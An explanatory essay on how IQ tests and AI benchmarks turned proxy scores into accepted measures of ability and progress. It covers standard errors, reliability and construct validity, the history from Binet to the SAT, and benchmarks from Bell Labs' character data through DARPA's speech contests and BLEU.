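# How Numerical Benchmarks and Proxy Measures Come to Define Progress in AI and Psychological Testing

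## What test scores and benchmark scores are made of

Intelligence tests and AI benchmarks assign a number to an ability that nobody can observe directly. A psychologist estimates a child's intelligence by giving the child a set of puzzles and counting the right answers. An AI researcher uses a set of math problems in much the same way to estimate how well a language model (a program that produces text by predicting the next word) can reason about mathematics. Schools use these scores to place pupils, and employers use them to choose between applicants. AI companies cite them when announcing new models, and policymakers treat them as a sign of how fast AI is advancing.

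The *construct* is the attribute a test is meant to measure. For the psychologist, it is intelligence. For GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems for language models, it is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", according to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. A *proxy measure* is something countable that stands in for what one wants to know, such as the number of sequences a child completes correctly or the share of GSM8K problems on which the model's answer exactly matches the key. A *criterion* is an outcome outside the test that the score should predict. When an employer tests applicants, the criterion is usually job performance. For a mathematics benchmark, it might be whether the model can file a tax return or price an insurance policy, the sort of thing users care about according to *Quantifying construct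 validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026).

### The parts of a mental test

A mental test has items, a scoring rule, a reference group and a scale. The items are the individual questions or puzzles, and the scoring rule turns the answers into a raw score, typically the number correct. A raw score of 31 means little by itself, since the items might be easy or hard. Test makers therefore give the same items to a large sample of people, the reference group, and define what each score means by comparing it with that sample's scores, which is called *norming*. The scale is the set of numbers test makers use to report the result.

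The oldest IQ scale used age as its yardstick. In the tests that descend from the one Alfred Binet built for French schoolchildren, an item belonged to the nine-year level if most nine-year-olds passed it, according to EBSCO's *Intelligence quotient (IQ)*, and the levels a child could manage gave the child's mental age. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern divided mental age by actual age. Lewis Terman, at Stanford, multiplied the ratio by 100 in 1916:

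IQ = (mental age ÷ chronological age) × 100

A five-year-old with a mental age of four scores 4 ÷ 5 × 100 = 80. An eight-year-old who answers like a typical ten-year-old scores 125.

The same lag lowers the ratio less as a child grows. Being a year behind lowers a five-year-old's score by 20 points but a ten-year-old's by only 10. The formula doesn't work for adults, because test performance does not keep rising with age as it does in childhood. Macmillan's *Early and Modern Tests of Mental Abilities*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a 40-year-old who does as well as an average 20-year-old. Stern's formula gives that person an IQ of 50, which would put an ordinary adult in the range of intellectual disability.

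Modern tests drop mental age and report how far a person stands from the average of people of the same age. The unit of distance is the standard deviation (SD), the usual statistical measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The number of standard deviations above or below the average is the standardised score, z, and the *deviation IQ* is

IQ = 100 + 15 × z

Suppose that 30-year-olds in the reference group get 50 items right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A 30-year-old who gets 62 right is 1.2 standard deviations above average and has an IQ of 118, while one who gets 40 right has an IQ of 85. In practice, test makers usually adjust the raw scores first so that they follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of people between 85 and 115 on the IQ scale and about 2% above 130.

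Those proportions come from the choice of scale, not from a discovery about minds, and an IQ of 100 is not twice the ability of an IQ of 50. The scale can also hide progress. If everyone in a population starts getting more items right, the next norming sets the average back to 100, and the improvement disappears from the reported scores.

### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) breaks a benchmark down into a learning problem, a dataset split into training and test sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The learning problem is to name the digit in each image. Researchers build their systems on the training images and score them on the test images. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images the system labels correctly, and the leaderboard ranks systems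 by it. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so MNIST no longer separates good systems from very good ones, which is called *saturation*.

Builders split the data into training and test sets to catch memorising. A program that has stored every training image and its label will score perfectly on those images but may be useless on any others. A 1973 textbook, quoted in Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), calls the mistake of scoring a system on such data "testing on the training data". Builders may do whatever they like with the training set, because the score comes from examples the system was not trained on. Hardt and Recht point out that this arrangement is weakened by reuse, since popular test sets go through tens of thousands of evaluations and builders adjust their next attempt to the last result.

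Most benchmarks for language models no longer include training data, only test questions. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, so whether the questions are new to the model depends on what that text contained. If it included the questions or their answers, researchers call this *contamination*. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a testing programme that uses datasets developers cannot see, partly to avoid contamination, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

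Benchmarks usually lack a reference group. An IQ of 80 places someone one and a third standard deviations below the average for their age, but a score of 80% on GSM8K means only that a model solved four out of five of those problems, and it doesn't show whether they were hard. Readers generally compare the score with those of other models on the leaderboard, and sometimes with human performance. Bean and colleagues found a human comparison in 32.4% of the papers they reviewed. One advantage of having no norms is that a percentage on a fixed set of questions can rise from year to year, while the average IQ by design cannot.

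### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 questions right. If the 500 are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions, another draw would have produced a slightly different score. The *standard error* is the typical size of that difference. For questions marked simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

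where p is the share correct and n the number of questions. Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = √0.00032, or about 0.018, which is 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.

The uncertainty is larger when two models are compared. If both score around 80%, each on its own 500 questions, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a lead has to be about 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the differences question by question. If the two sets of question scores correlate at 0.5, the lead needed drops to about 3.5 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, or 2,000 per model. A one-point lead on a 500-question benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, yet only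 16.0% of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Even the 1.8 points may be too low, because the formula assumes the questions are independent. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions about it. When Miller allowed for this clustering in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

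The size of the error also depends on which kind of accuracy we are estimating. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of questions like them. The error in benchmark accuracy comes only from the model's inconsistency, since a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Generalized accuracy adds the error from which questions happened to be selected. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims about progress nearly always concern generalized accuracy, so they need the wider error bars.

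### Reliability

Psychologists have long treated a test score as a true score plus random error. The true score is the average a person would get over many equivalent sittings, and the error comes from things such as lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true scores. If an intelligence test is reliable, people rank in nearly the same order when they take it again, and AI systems tested on a reliable safety benchmark get nearly the same ratings when a different grader marks their answers.

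The definition leads directly to an error bar for one person. If reliability is the true share of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the error share is 1 minus reliability. Taking the square root gives the *standard error of measurement*:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.96, the standard error of measurement is 15 × 0.2 = 3 IQ points, so someone who scores 100 has a 95% interval of roughly 94 to 106. At a reliability of 0.90, the error is 4.7 points and the interval runs from about 91 to 109. The formula covers only the kinds of error that went into the reliability estimate, and switching to a different test can change a score by more than the formula suggests. In a comparison of three well-known IQ tests, one pupil scored 90, 95 and 111.

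Reliability depends on who takes the test as well as on the test. If each model in the 500-question example gets its own random draw of questions, the error variance is about 3.2 (1.8 squared, before rounding). If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100 and reliability is 100 ÷ 103.2, or 0.97. Among only the leading models, true scores might have a standard deviation of 2 points, which would lower reliability to 4 ÷ 7.2, or about 0.56, with no change in the questions. The same benchmark can therefore separate weak models from strong ones very well but rank the top five poorly.

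Free-text answers add a further source of error because another language model often marks them. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used three language models as judges to rate 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges over particular responses for another 16.7%. In this application and another on political ideology, standard errors calculated the usual way were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding questions does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge.

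### Reliable scores that measure the wrong thing

A test can pass all these checks and still measure something other than what its name suggests. *Construct validity* is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct. If children who are still learning English take a mathematics test with wordy questions, their scores may be very stable from week to week but will partly reflect reading ability. A language model that has memorised the answers to a reasoning benchmark will get the same high score every time, whether or not it can reason.

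Repeating the test does not reveal either problem, because the distortion shifts the score in the same direction each time. The reliability formula includes any such stable effect in the true score. A test labeled "mathematics" that measures reading ability can therefore have a small standard error of measurement, which can make the label look more trustworthy than it is.

GSM8K is a milder and more typical case. Its creators attribute its difficulty to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, for which they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues note that performance drops significantly on newly written problems of the same kind, which they take as a likely sign of contamination. They still consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but are less comfortable when people treat it as a measure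 of "logical reasoning". The same score supports the narrower claim better than the broader one, which is why the professional standards for psychological testing attach validity to a particular interpretation of a score and not to the test. Of the 445 papers, 53.4% offered some evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

Scores are interesting because of the ambitious claims people base on them. On ImageNet, a benchmark for labelling photographs, the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress in computer vision. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, that interpretation requires separate evidence that the error rates hold for new images of the same kind, then for other collections of images, and then for image classification as a general task. Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly skip these steps and report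 benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves. Intelligence testing has the same gap between the items people answer and the ability inferred from their answers.

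## How mental tests became the accepted measure of intelligence

The first widely used intelligence scale grew out of a problem in school administration. In October 1904, the French minister of public instruction appointed a commission on the education of children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. The commission decided that no child should go to a special class without an examination, but it did not specify what the examiner should ask. Alfred Binet, a psychologist on the commission, and Théodore Simon, a young doctor, set out to develop a method for examining the children.

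Binet and Simon hoped their tests would replace the impressions of doctors, who often contradicted each other. *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), an English collection of their papers, describes a child who came to an asylum with four medical certificates. One doctor had written "imbecile", and the others "idiot", "feeble-minded" and "degenerate". These were clinical terms at the time. "Idiot" meant the most severe disability, followed by "imbecile" and then *débile*, for which American psychologists used "moron". Binet and Simon worried about errors because a place in a special class would stay on a child's record.

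Francis Galton, the English pioneer of research on individual differences, had earlier tried to measure intelligence by the sharpness of the senses, according to Minton's (1998) *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level"*. Binet thought the senses mattered little, since Helen Keller was blind and deaf but very intelligent. His tasks called mostly for judgement. In one, the examiner folds a sheet of paper in four, cuts a triangle out of the folded edge, and asks the child to draw how the sheet will look unfolded.

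The 1905 version put thirty such tests in order of difficulty. In 1908, Binet and Simon grouped the tests by age, with copying a diamond and repeating five digits at the seven-year level. They chose the level for each test by trying it on schoolchildren. The American journalist Lippmann (1922) writes in *Debunking Intelligence Experts* that a test was assigned to an age if about 65% to 75% of children that age passed it. A different percentage would have changed how many children counted as behind. The trial groups were small, with ten children for each age from three to six and fifteen for each age from seven to twelve, according to the translator's preface to Binet and Simon (1915), *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children*.

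A child's mental level was the highest age at which the child passed every test but one, plus a year for every five tests passed beyond that. When Binet and Simon tried the scale on 203 Paris pupils, 103 were at the level of their own age, 44 were ahead and 56 were behind.

### Binet's warnings

Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, wrote that the scale did not strictly measure intelligence, because the difference between two minds can't be measured like the difference between two lengths. The scale ranked children, which he considered as good as a measure for practical purposes. It described only a child's present state, and Binet declined to say whether backwardness was inborn or whether the child would catch up. He wanted examiners to combine the scale with a medical examination and a test of school knowledge.

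In 1908 Binet and Simon added further cautions. They said that their rule for working out a mental level was partly arbitrary and that another rule would have given different results. They also said that examiners had to interpret the answers, because the scale did not produce a result automatically as a railway station's weighing machine does. A year later Binet attacked the idea that intelligence is a fixed quantity. He estimated that pupils who entered the new special classes three years behind were only two years behind after a year there, but admitted that he could not separate the gain in intelligence from the gain in schooling.

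In 1905 Binet also believed, less cautiously, that his tests measured "natural intelligence" completely apart from schooling. By 1908 he and Simon listed schooling and family background among the things that affected the result. Later testers could find support in his work for either position, but the claim to measure natural intelligence was more useful to them.

### From Paris to Stanford

Henry Goddard brought the scale to America. He ran a research laboratory at the Training School in Vineland, New Jersey, an institution for the feeble-minded, and needed a way to classify the residents. When he first read the 1908 scale, he thought it far too simple, but he tried it and found that its results matched the staff's existing opinions of the children. This convinced him, although it was weak evidence because a test was supposed to improve on those opinions.

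Goddard then published a 16-page summary of Binet and Simon's 90-page paper, the one that contained the warnings about arbitrary rules and interpretation. By 1916 his laboratory had distributed 22,000 copies and 88,000 record forms. He came to regret the summary because critics were attacking a scale they had seen only in condensed form, so he published the full translation. Binet and Simon's own 1911 manual also left out "all theory, philosophy, and discussion" and referred interested readers to their journal articles. Its American translator, Clara Harrison Town, complained that many people were using the method with little guidance beyond the list of tests.

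Lewis Terman of Stanford University produced the version that became standard. According to New Learning Online's *Gould on the Mismeasure of Man*, he raised the number of tasks from 54 to 90 and extended the scale to adults. He reported results as an IQ and intended the scale for schools. In *The Measurement of Intelligence*, Terman (1916) estimated that between a third and a half of American pupils failed to advance through the grades on schedule, and that more than a tenth of the $400 million spent on instruction each year went to re-teaching. He wanted every child who was failing, or likely to fail, to take a mental test lasting less than an hour. The result would replace trial and error, as well as teachers' estimates, which he considered unreliable.

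Terman based his norms for children largely on 905 pupils aged 5 to 14, or about 90 for each year of age. He tested Californians in communities he judged to be of average social status, rather than a random sample of the country, so the "average American child" of the Stanford-Binet was really the average child in those communities. This was a greater weakness than the small size of the sample. If IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the average of 90 randomly chosen children has a standard error of only 15 ÷ √90, or 1.6 points.

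Terman claimed much more for the result than Binet had. He attributed the differences between pupils to "original mental endowment" and wrote that about 2% of schoolchildren would never develop beyond the level of an average 11- or 12-year-old, the sort of prognosis Binet had refused to give. Minton (1998), in *Commentary on "New methods for the diagnosis of the intellectual level"*, draws the same contrast between Binet's caution and Terman's much broader programme. Terman did insist that examiners learn the procedure in every detail, but his cautions were mostly about how to give the test, while Binet had worried at least as much about what the result meant.

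### The army tests

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the army had to find officers quickly among huge numbers of recruits and reject men who could not serve. Officers usually judged men they barely knew. Robert Yerkes, president of the American Psychological Association, proposed using mental tests instead. The Stanford-Binet required one examiner for each person, so Yerkes assembled a committee, including Goddard and Terman, to write tests that hundreds of men could take together. Men who could read English took Army Alpha, and those who could not took Army Beta, which used pictures and symbols.

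About 1.7 million men took the tests. Lippmann reproduces the grades that writers of the time were quoting:

| Grade | Share of men |
|---|---|
| A | 4.5% |
| B | 9% |
| C+ | 16.5% |
| C | 25% |
| C− | 20% |
| D | 15% |
| D− | 10% |

The A meant "very superior intelligence". Lothrop Stoddard, a popular writer on race and civilisation, concluded from the table that only about four and a half million Americans were talented.

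Lippmann found in the army psychologists' own account that they had chosen the number of items and the time limits so that no more than 5% of an average group could finish. The army wanted about 5% of recruits for officer training, and 4.5% got an A. Lippmann observed that if the army had wanted half as many officers, shorter time limits would have made men with an A look even scarcer.

He simplified slightly. A man could get an A on Alpha without finishing, because he needed only 135 of the 212 points, so the share who got an A also depended on the cut-off. His conclusion still holds, because the committee chose the cut-off too. The test could show which recruits were quicker at these problems, which was nearly all the army needed, but not how many Americans were very intelligent. Yerkes and his colleague Clarence Yoakum had warned that the test was "not prepared for civilian use" and was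 dangerous in inexpert hands because it was so easy to give.

### An average mental age of fourteen

The army tests' most notorious finding came from converting point scores into mental ages, which psychologists did by matching them to Stanford-Binet results. On the Stanford-Binet scale, the average adult had a mental age of 16, because Terman assumed that intelligence stopped growing at about that age. The converted scores of nearly 100,000 white draftees averaged roughly 14, and the army's official report put the average nearer 13. Readers concluded that the typical American man had the intelligence of a boy.

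Lippmann called the claim nonsense. A mental age is a comparison with an average, and the average adult can't be less intelligent than the average adult, just as the average mile can't be three quarters of a mile long. The army had found that its draftees scored lower, on average, than the psychologists' reference group. Terman's formula counts every adult as 16, so a mental age of 14 gives an IQ of 14 ÷ 16 × 100, or 87.5. If the psychologists had used the draftees as the reference group, the same men would have averaged 100.

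The army's report warned that the figure of 16 came from only 62 people. Lippmann found a count of 400 elsewhere in Terman's book and used that because it was more favorable to Terman. Both he and the army emphasized sample size, but a small sample probably isn't the whole explanation. With a standard deviation of 15, the average of 62 randomly chosen adults would fall within about 4 points of the true average 95% of the time, and the gap here was 12.5 points. It seems much more likely that the 62 Californians were unusual. About half of them were high-school pupils over sixteen, at a time when most Americans had left school by that age. Lippmann also doubted, in a footnote, that the draftees were a fair sample of the country.

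### Lippmann's case and Terman's reply

Lippmann published his criticisms in six essays in the *New Republic* in the autumn of 1922. He disputed that the tests measured intelligence, and even more strongly that they measured something people inherit. He did not oppose testing itself. He thought the tests would probably sort pupils into classes better than school examinations did, and he accepted that the army had got what it needed from them.

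Lippmann thought mental tests ranked people the way someone without scales ranks pebbles. The person can put the pebbles in order by holding one in each hand, and can call the middle one the standard, but doesn't learn what any of them weighs. Terman had pointed out that IQs followed a bell curve. Lippmann replied that tossing a coin many times for each child and counting the heads would produce an even better one.

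Lippmann took the agreement between the tests more seriously. Scores on Alpha and Beta had a correlation of 0.80, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. He concluded that the tests measured some real ability, though perhaps only the ability to solve puzzles. (The English psychologist Charles Spearman had already proposed that a single general factor explained such correlations.) The evidence from outside the tests was weak. Terman's IQs correlated at 0.45 with teachers' ratings of schoolwork, though Lippmann conceded that the teachers might be wrong. It was too early to judge success in later life, because the oldest children in Terman's original group were only 22 to 24.

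The argument over heredity centered on one set of figures. Terman had divided 492 children into five social groups and found that the median IQ rose from 85 in the lowest to 106 or 107 in the top two. He reasoned that if the home were responsible, its effect should build up over time. Instead, the correlation between IQ and social status fell from 0.43 at ages five to eight to 0.29 at twelve to fourteen, so he credited inborn ability. Lippmann answered that children spend less of their lives at home as they grow older, so the correlation should fall if homes did matter. I find it hard to see how these numbers could settle the question, since both explanations fit them and Terman's observations started at age four, after what may be the most important years. Lippmann left open whether intelligence was inherited and said only that the tests couldn't show it.

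Lippmann also thought the IQ scale encouraged people to believe that intelligence is a fixed endowment. A child's IQ can stay at 102 for years while the child learns an enormous amount. Lippmann imagined a boy whose weight gains, measured against the average for his age, give "weight quotients" of 101, 102 and 101. In the example, a theorist concludes from these numbers that diet has no effect on weight.

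Terman replied in the same magazine that December with "The Great Conspiracy". Much of it was ridicule. He compared Lippmann to William Jennings Bryan, the politician then campaigning against the theory of evolution, and treated the dispute as one for specialists. He joked that psychologists had better start investigating the effects of baby talk and different makes of safety pin on IQ, but this did not answer the objection that he had no data on early childhood. But he was already collecting some of the other evidence Lippmann wanted. In 1921 he had begun a study of about 1,500 high-scoring Californian children, which continued into their old age. In response to the complaint that nobody had defined intelligence, another psychologist, Edwin Boring, defined it in 1923 as what the tests test.

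### Schools, sterilisation and immigration

The debate did little to slow the spread of testing. Terman, Yerkes and others had already turned the army examinations into the National Intelligence Tests, which schools could give to a whole class at once from 1920. The tests gave principals a quick way to divide crowded, mixed classes without the trained examiner Binet had thought essential. Binet had also argued that intelligence could change. But about thirty years after the first scale, TIME's *Education* said that most testers believed intelligence did not change, and that Binet had relied on this principle.

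Institutions also used mental ages as evidence in court. In a passage reproduced by the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology, Terman predicted that tests would bring tens of thousands of "high-grade defectives" under society's surveillance and eventually curtail their reproduction. Several American states already had sterilisation laws. Virginia passed one in 1924 and chose Carrie Buck, a young woman to whom examiners had given a mental age of nine, for its test case. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1927. Binet had offered his scale as a way to protect children from careless labels and had refused to say whether a low score was permanent or inherited, but Virginia's case depended on its being both.

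The best-known use of the scores in the immigration debates was *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) by Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the army tests. Brigham sorted the army results by country of birth and concluded that immigrants from northern Europe were more intelligent than those from southern and eastern Europe. His data gave strong reason to doubt this, because immigrants scored higher the longer they had lived in the United States. The obvious explanation is that they had learned English and become familiar with American life, but Brigham decided that the intelligence of new immigrants had been falling.

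Congress sharply restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe in 1924. Supporters of restriction cited the tests, but Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein examined the congressional record in 1983 and found that the tests had hardly figured in the debates. Congress had also passed its first quota law in 1921, before Brigham's book appeared. Historians have often given the tests part of the blame for the restrictions, but the scores probably lent scientific respectability to a policy that already had enough support in Congress to pass.

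Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930, six years after the immigration law took effect, and wrote that his earlier study was "without foundation". He now held that psychologists could not use tests in English to compare groups who had grown up with different languages. He also objected to adding the parts of the army test into a single total, because the parts did not measure the same thing.

### The SAT

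Brigham had meanwhile built the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), for which he is now remembered. The College Entrance Examination Board, an association of colleges, set essay examinations based on what a fairly small number of preparatory schools taught. It wanted a test that would let colleges compare applicants from very different schools, and it put Brigham in charge of developing one. About 8,000 candidates took the first SAT in June 1926. Like Army Alpha, on which Brigham drew, it was long and fast, with 315 questions in just over an hour and a half.

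The board presented the score as a supplement to school records and warned against relying on it too heavily. Brigham came to regard the belief that tests measured native intelligence, apart from schooling, as one of the great fallacies in the history of science. But the word "aptitude" in the test's name suggested something close to that belief, and the score gradually became the main measure of applicants. In 1942, under wartime pressure to admit students faster, the board dropped its essay examinations and kept the SAT.

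Like Terman's test, which compared people with a sample of Californians, the SAT used a reference group. The College Board set the average verbal score of the candidates who took the test in April 1941 at 500, with a standard deviation of 100, and tied later scores to that group until 1995. Because the reference group stayed fixed, the average could change over time, and by the early 1990s the verbal average had fallen to about 425. The fall was partly due to a much larger and more varied group of students applying to college, so it did not simply reflect a decline in ability.

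### The profession writes rules

By mid-century, publishers were selling many tests to schools, clinics and employers, who had little way of knowing which ones were good. The American Psychological Association responded in 1954 with *Technical Recommendations for Psychological Tests and Diagnostic Techniques*, which mainly set rules for test manuals. Publishers should describe the people whose scores were used to set the norms, report reliability, and give evidence for each kind of conclusion they recommended drawing from the scores. A general statement that a test was "valid" was not enough. The document also introduced the term "construct validity" for cases such as intelligence, where no single outcome can serve as the standard for judging whether scores are correct.

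Two educational associations issued a companion document for achievement tests in 1955, and the three bodies produced joint standards in 1966, which they revised in 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014. The early editions concentrated on what publishers should disclose. The 1974 edition gave much more attention to the people who use tests. By then, American courts had begun to examine whether employment tests kept out black applicants without predicting job performance. The 2014 edition treats fairness as a foundation of testing, alongside validity and reliability.

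Many of the cautions lost as testing moved from Paris to the army camps are now official guidance. Under the standards, evidence that a test can sort recruits does not support a claim about the intelligence of a nation. Schools are also advised not to base a major decision about a pupil on one test score alone, and Binet gave similar advice in 1905. The associations cannot enforce the standards, but courts and government agencies refer to them, and a publisher or school that ignores them may have to explain why.

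## How shared benchmarks became the accepted measure of progress in AI

In the 1950s several American laboratories were writing programs to read handwritten characters, and each tested its program on its own samples. Nobody could tell whether a high score came from a better program or from neater samples. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, built a scanner that recorded characters on punch cards. They had 50 people write the 26 capital letters and ten digits, producing 1,800 characters, each stored as a 12-by-12 grid of black or white squares.

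Highleyman and Kamentsky then tried other researchers' methods on these characters. Woody Bledsoe and Iben Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method. When reproduced on the new data, it got 19.6% right (Orr and Kang, 2024, *AI as a Sport*). Random guessing among 36 characters would get about 3%, so the method worked, but far less well than its inventors' own test had suggested.

Bledsoe thought the figure was too low and asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the punch cards. Bledsoe adjusted his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which may have been the first use of separate training and test sets. The program got about 40% right, still far below the original claim. Bledsoe said there was too little data and that good results might need 1,000 alphabets. The two sides still disagreed, but they were now using the same set of characters.

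Other laboratories asked for copies. Hardt and Recht report that Chao Kong Chow, at the computer maker Burroughs, reached 58.3% accuracy with Bledsoe's division of the writers, and that a team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 68.3%. The ten test writers provided only 360 characters, so Chow's figure has a standard error of at least 2.6 points. The Stanford team also asked people to read the characters, and these readers identified only 84.3% correctly. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the coarse images, and the team recommended a finer grid and far more samples.

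Highleyman offered copies of his data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage, calling the data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". Orr and Kang credit the dataset with creating a community of researchers who could compare their results. This may overstate its influence, since Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than twenty copies ever existed and say that hardly anyone remembered them by the late 1980s. Benchmarks "hibernated throughout the 1970s", according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, and came back because funders wanted them.

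### Glamour and deceit

John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, did much to make funders suspicious. He led a pessimistic 1966 report on machine translation, and in 1969 he attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He likened the appeal of speech recognition to the appeal of schemes for "turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea, curing cancer". "To sell suckers," he wrote, "one uses deceit and offers glamor." He complained that the researchers behaved like mad inventors and that their demonstrations produced no sure knowledge.

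Koch and Peterson (2024) write in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that Pierce's criticism largely stopped American funding for speech and language research from 1970 to 1986, apart from one speech project in the early 1970s. In other areas of AI, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave a few leading laboratories millions of dollars a year with little oversight. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. An official history describes how one could gauge a project from the speaker's "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" and from the reactions of the other grant holders.

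This arrangement broke down in the 1980s. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, which applied hand-written rules, but these systems failed at ambitious tasks such as medical diagnosis. DARPA still wanted machines that could recognise speech, but it had a small budget for the work and needed to know whether the research it funded was making progress.

### The common task framework

Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed in 1985 that research groups compete on data they had not seen. His colleague Charles Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, started a programme based on the idea in 1986 and held the first contest in 1987. This became known as the *common task framework*. DARPA chose and precisely defined a task. The US standards agency, now called NIST, prepared shared data and held some back for testing. The groups built their systems, NIST scored them all on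 the hidden data by the same rule, and every group had to explain its methods. In speech recognition, the score was the share of words a system transcribed correctly.

In the 1987 contest, Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on hand-written rules about speech, and BBN Technologies, a research company, entered a statistical model that learned from recordings how likely one sound was to follow another. They were the only two entries. Some linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams took part the next year, and the statistical model beat the rule-based system decisively, a clearer result than years of argument between the two camps had produced.

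Researchers knew the score was crude, since it penalised a system equally for missing "the" and missing "not". The choice of speakers also limited what a score could show. TIMIT, a speech dataset that came out of the programme in 1988, contains recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. About 92% of the speakers were white and 70% were men, and most worked for Texas Instruments. Hardt and Recht note that early speech recognisers performed unequally across demographic groups.

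At first, officials who might buy the technology objected to the framework, saying that no amount of measuring would turn water into gasoline. Researchers resented having DARPA choose their problems and test them twice a year, and one compared it to being back in first grade. But they were soon testing their own systems every hour. They could set aside some recordings, change one part of the program, and have a computer calculate the new score. If the score rose, they kept the change. Researchers call this hill climbing, and it let them improve a system steadily without deciding which theory of speech was right.

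Some groups joined the evaluations without DARPA money because they wanted the data and a comparison with other teams. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, argues that no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. Church worked in the field that Wayne rescued and is writing a tribute, so the account may be too enthusiastic, but the return of funding is well documented.

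Other researchers soon built shared datasets without DARPA. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, started an online collection to compare his methods with other people's. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, followed in the 1990s, and one of its creators, Yann LeCun, kept a list of results on his website. By February 1999 the error rates on this early *leaderboard* ranged from 12% to 0.7%. The task was also easier than with NIST's original data. NIST had taken its training digits from census employees and its test digits from high-school students, so programs were tested on handwriting from a group they hadn't been trained on. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting the data into new training and test sets.

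### BLEU and the price of convenience

Unlike speech, which has one correct transcript, a sentence has many good translations. People therefore had to grade translation systems, which was too slow and expensive to do after every small change. As a substitute, Papineni, Roukos and two colleagues at IBM (2002) proposed in *Bleu* to count how many word sequences in a machine's translation also appear in translations by professionals.

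For sequences of n words, the precision pₙ is

pₙ = matching n-word sequences in the output ÷ all n-word sequences in the output

The matches are *clipped*, meaning that a sequence earns credit no more often than it occurs in any one of the human translations. Without this rule, an output consisting of "the" seven times would score 7 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat". With it, the score is 2 out of 7. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the precisions for sequences of one to four words and multiplies it by a *brevity penalty*, BP:

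BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the number of words in the output, and r is the number of words in the human reference translation closest to it in length. The penalty stops a system from raising its precision by translating only the easy parts. For example, a 9-word output with a 12-word reference loses about 28% of its score.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, give an example from a news story about the extradition of Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela, a Colombian drug trafficker. The machine's sentence begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and, after a comma, ends "which will to Miami, Florida." Counting punctuation marks as words, it has 18 words. Four human translations serve as references, and the matches are as follows:

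| Sequence length | Sequences in the output | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 2 words | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 words | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 words | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

The three single words that do not count as matches are "when", "taken" and the second comma, which clipping excludes because no human translation has more than one. The closest reference also has 18 words, so there is no brevity penalty. The product of the four precisions is 0.0306, and the BLEU score is its fourth root, about 0.42. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the score, because a single sentence often has no four-word match and would score zero.

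The same example shows a weakness. The sentence contains eight blocks of words that can be reordered without losing any matches. There are 40,320 (8!) ways to arrange them, including one that starts "which will he was, when taken appeared calm", and all of them score at least 0.42. Replacing "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters" would not lower the score either, since the original words did not add to it.

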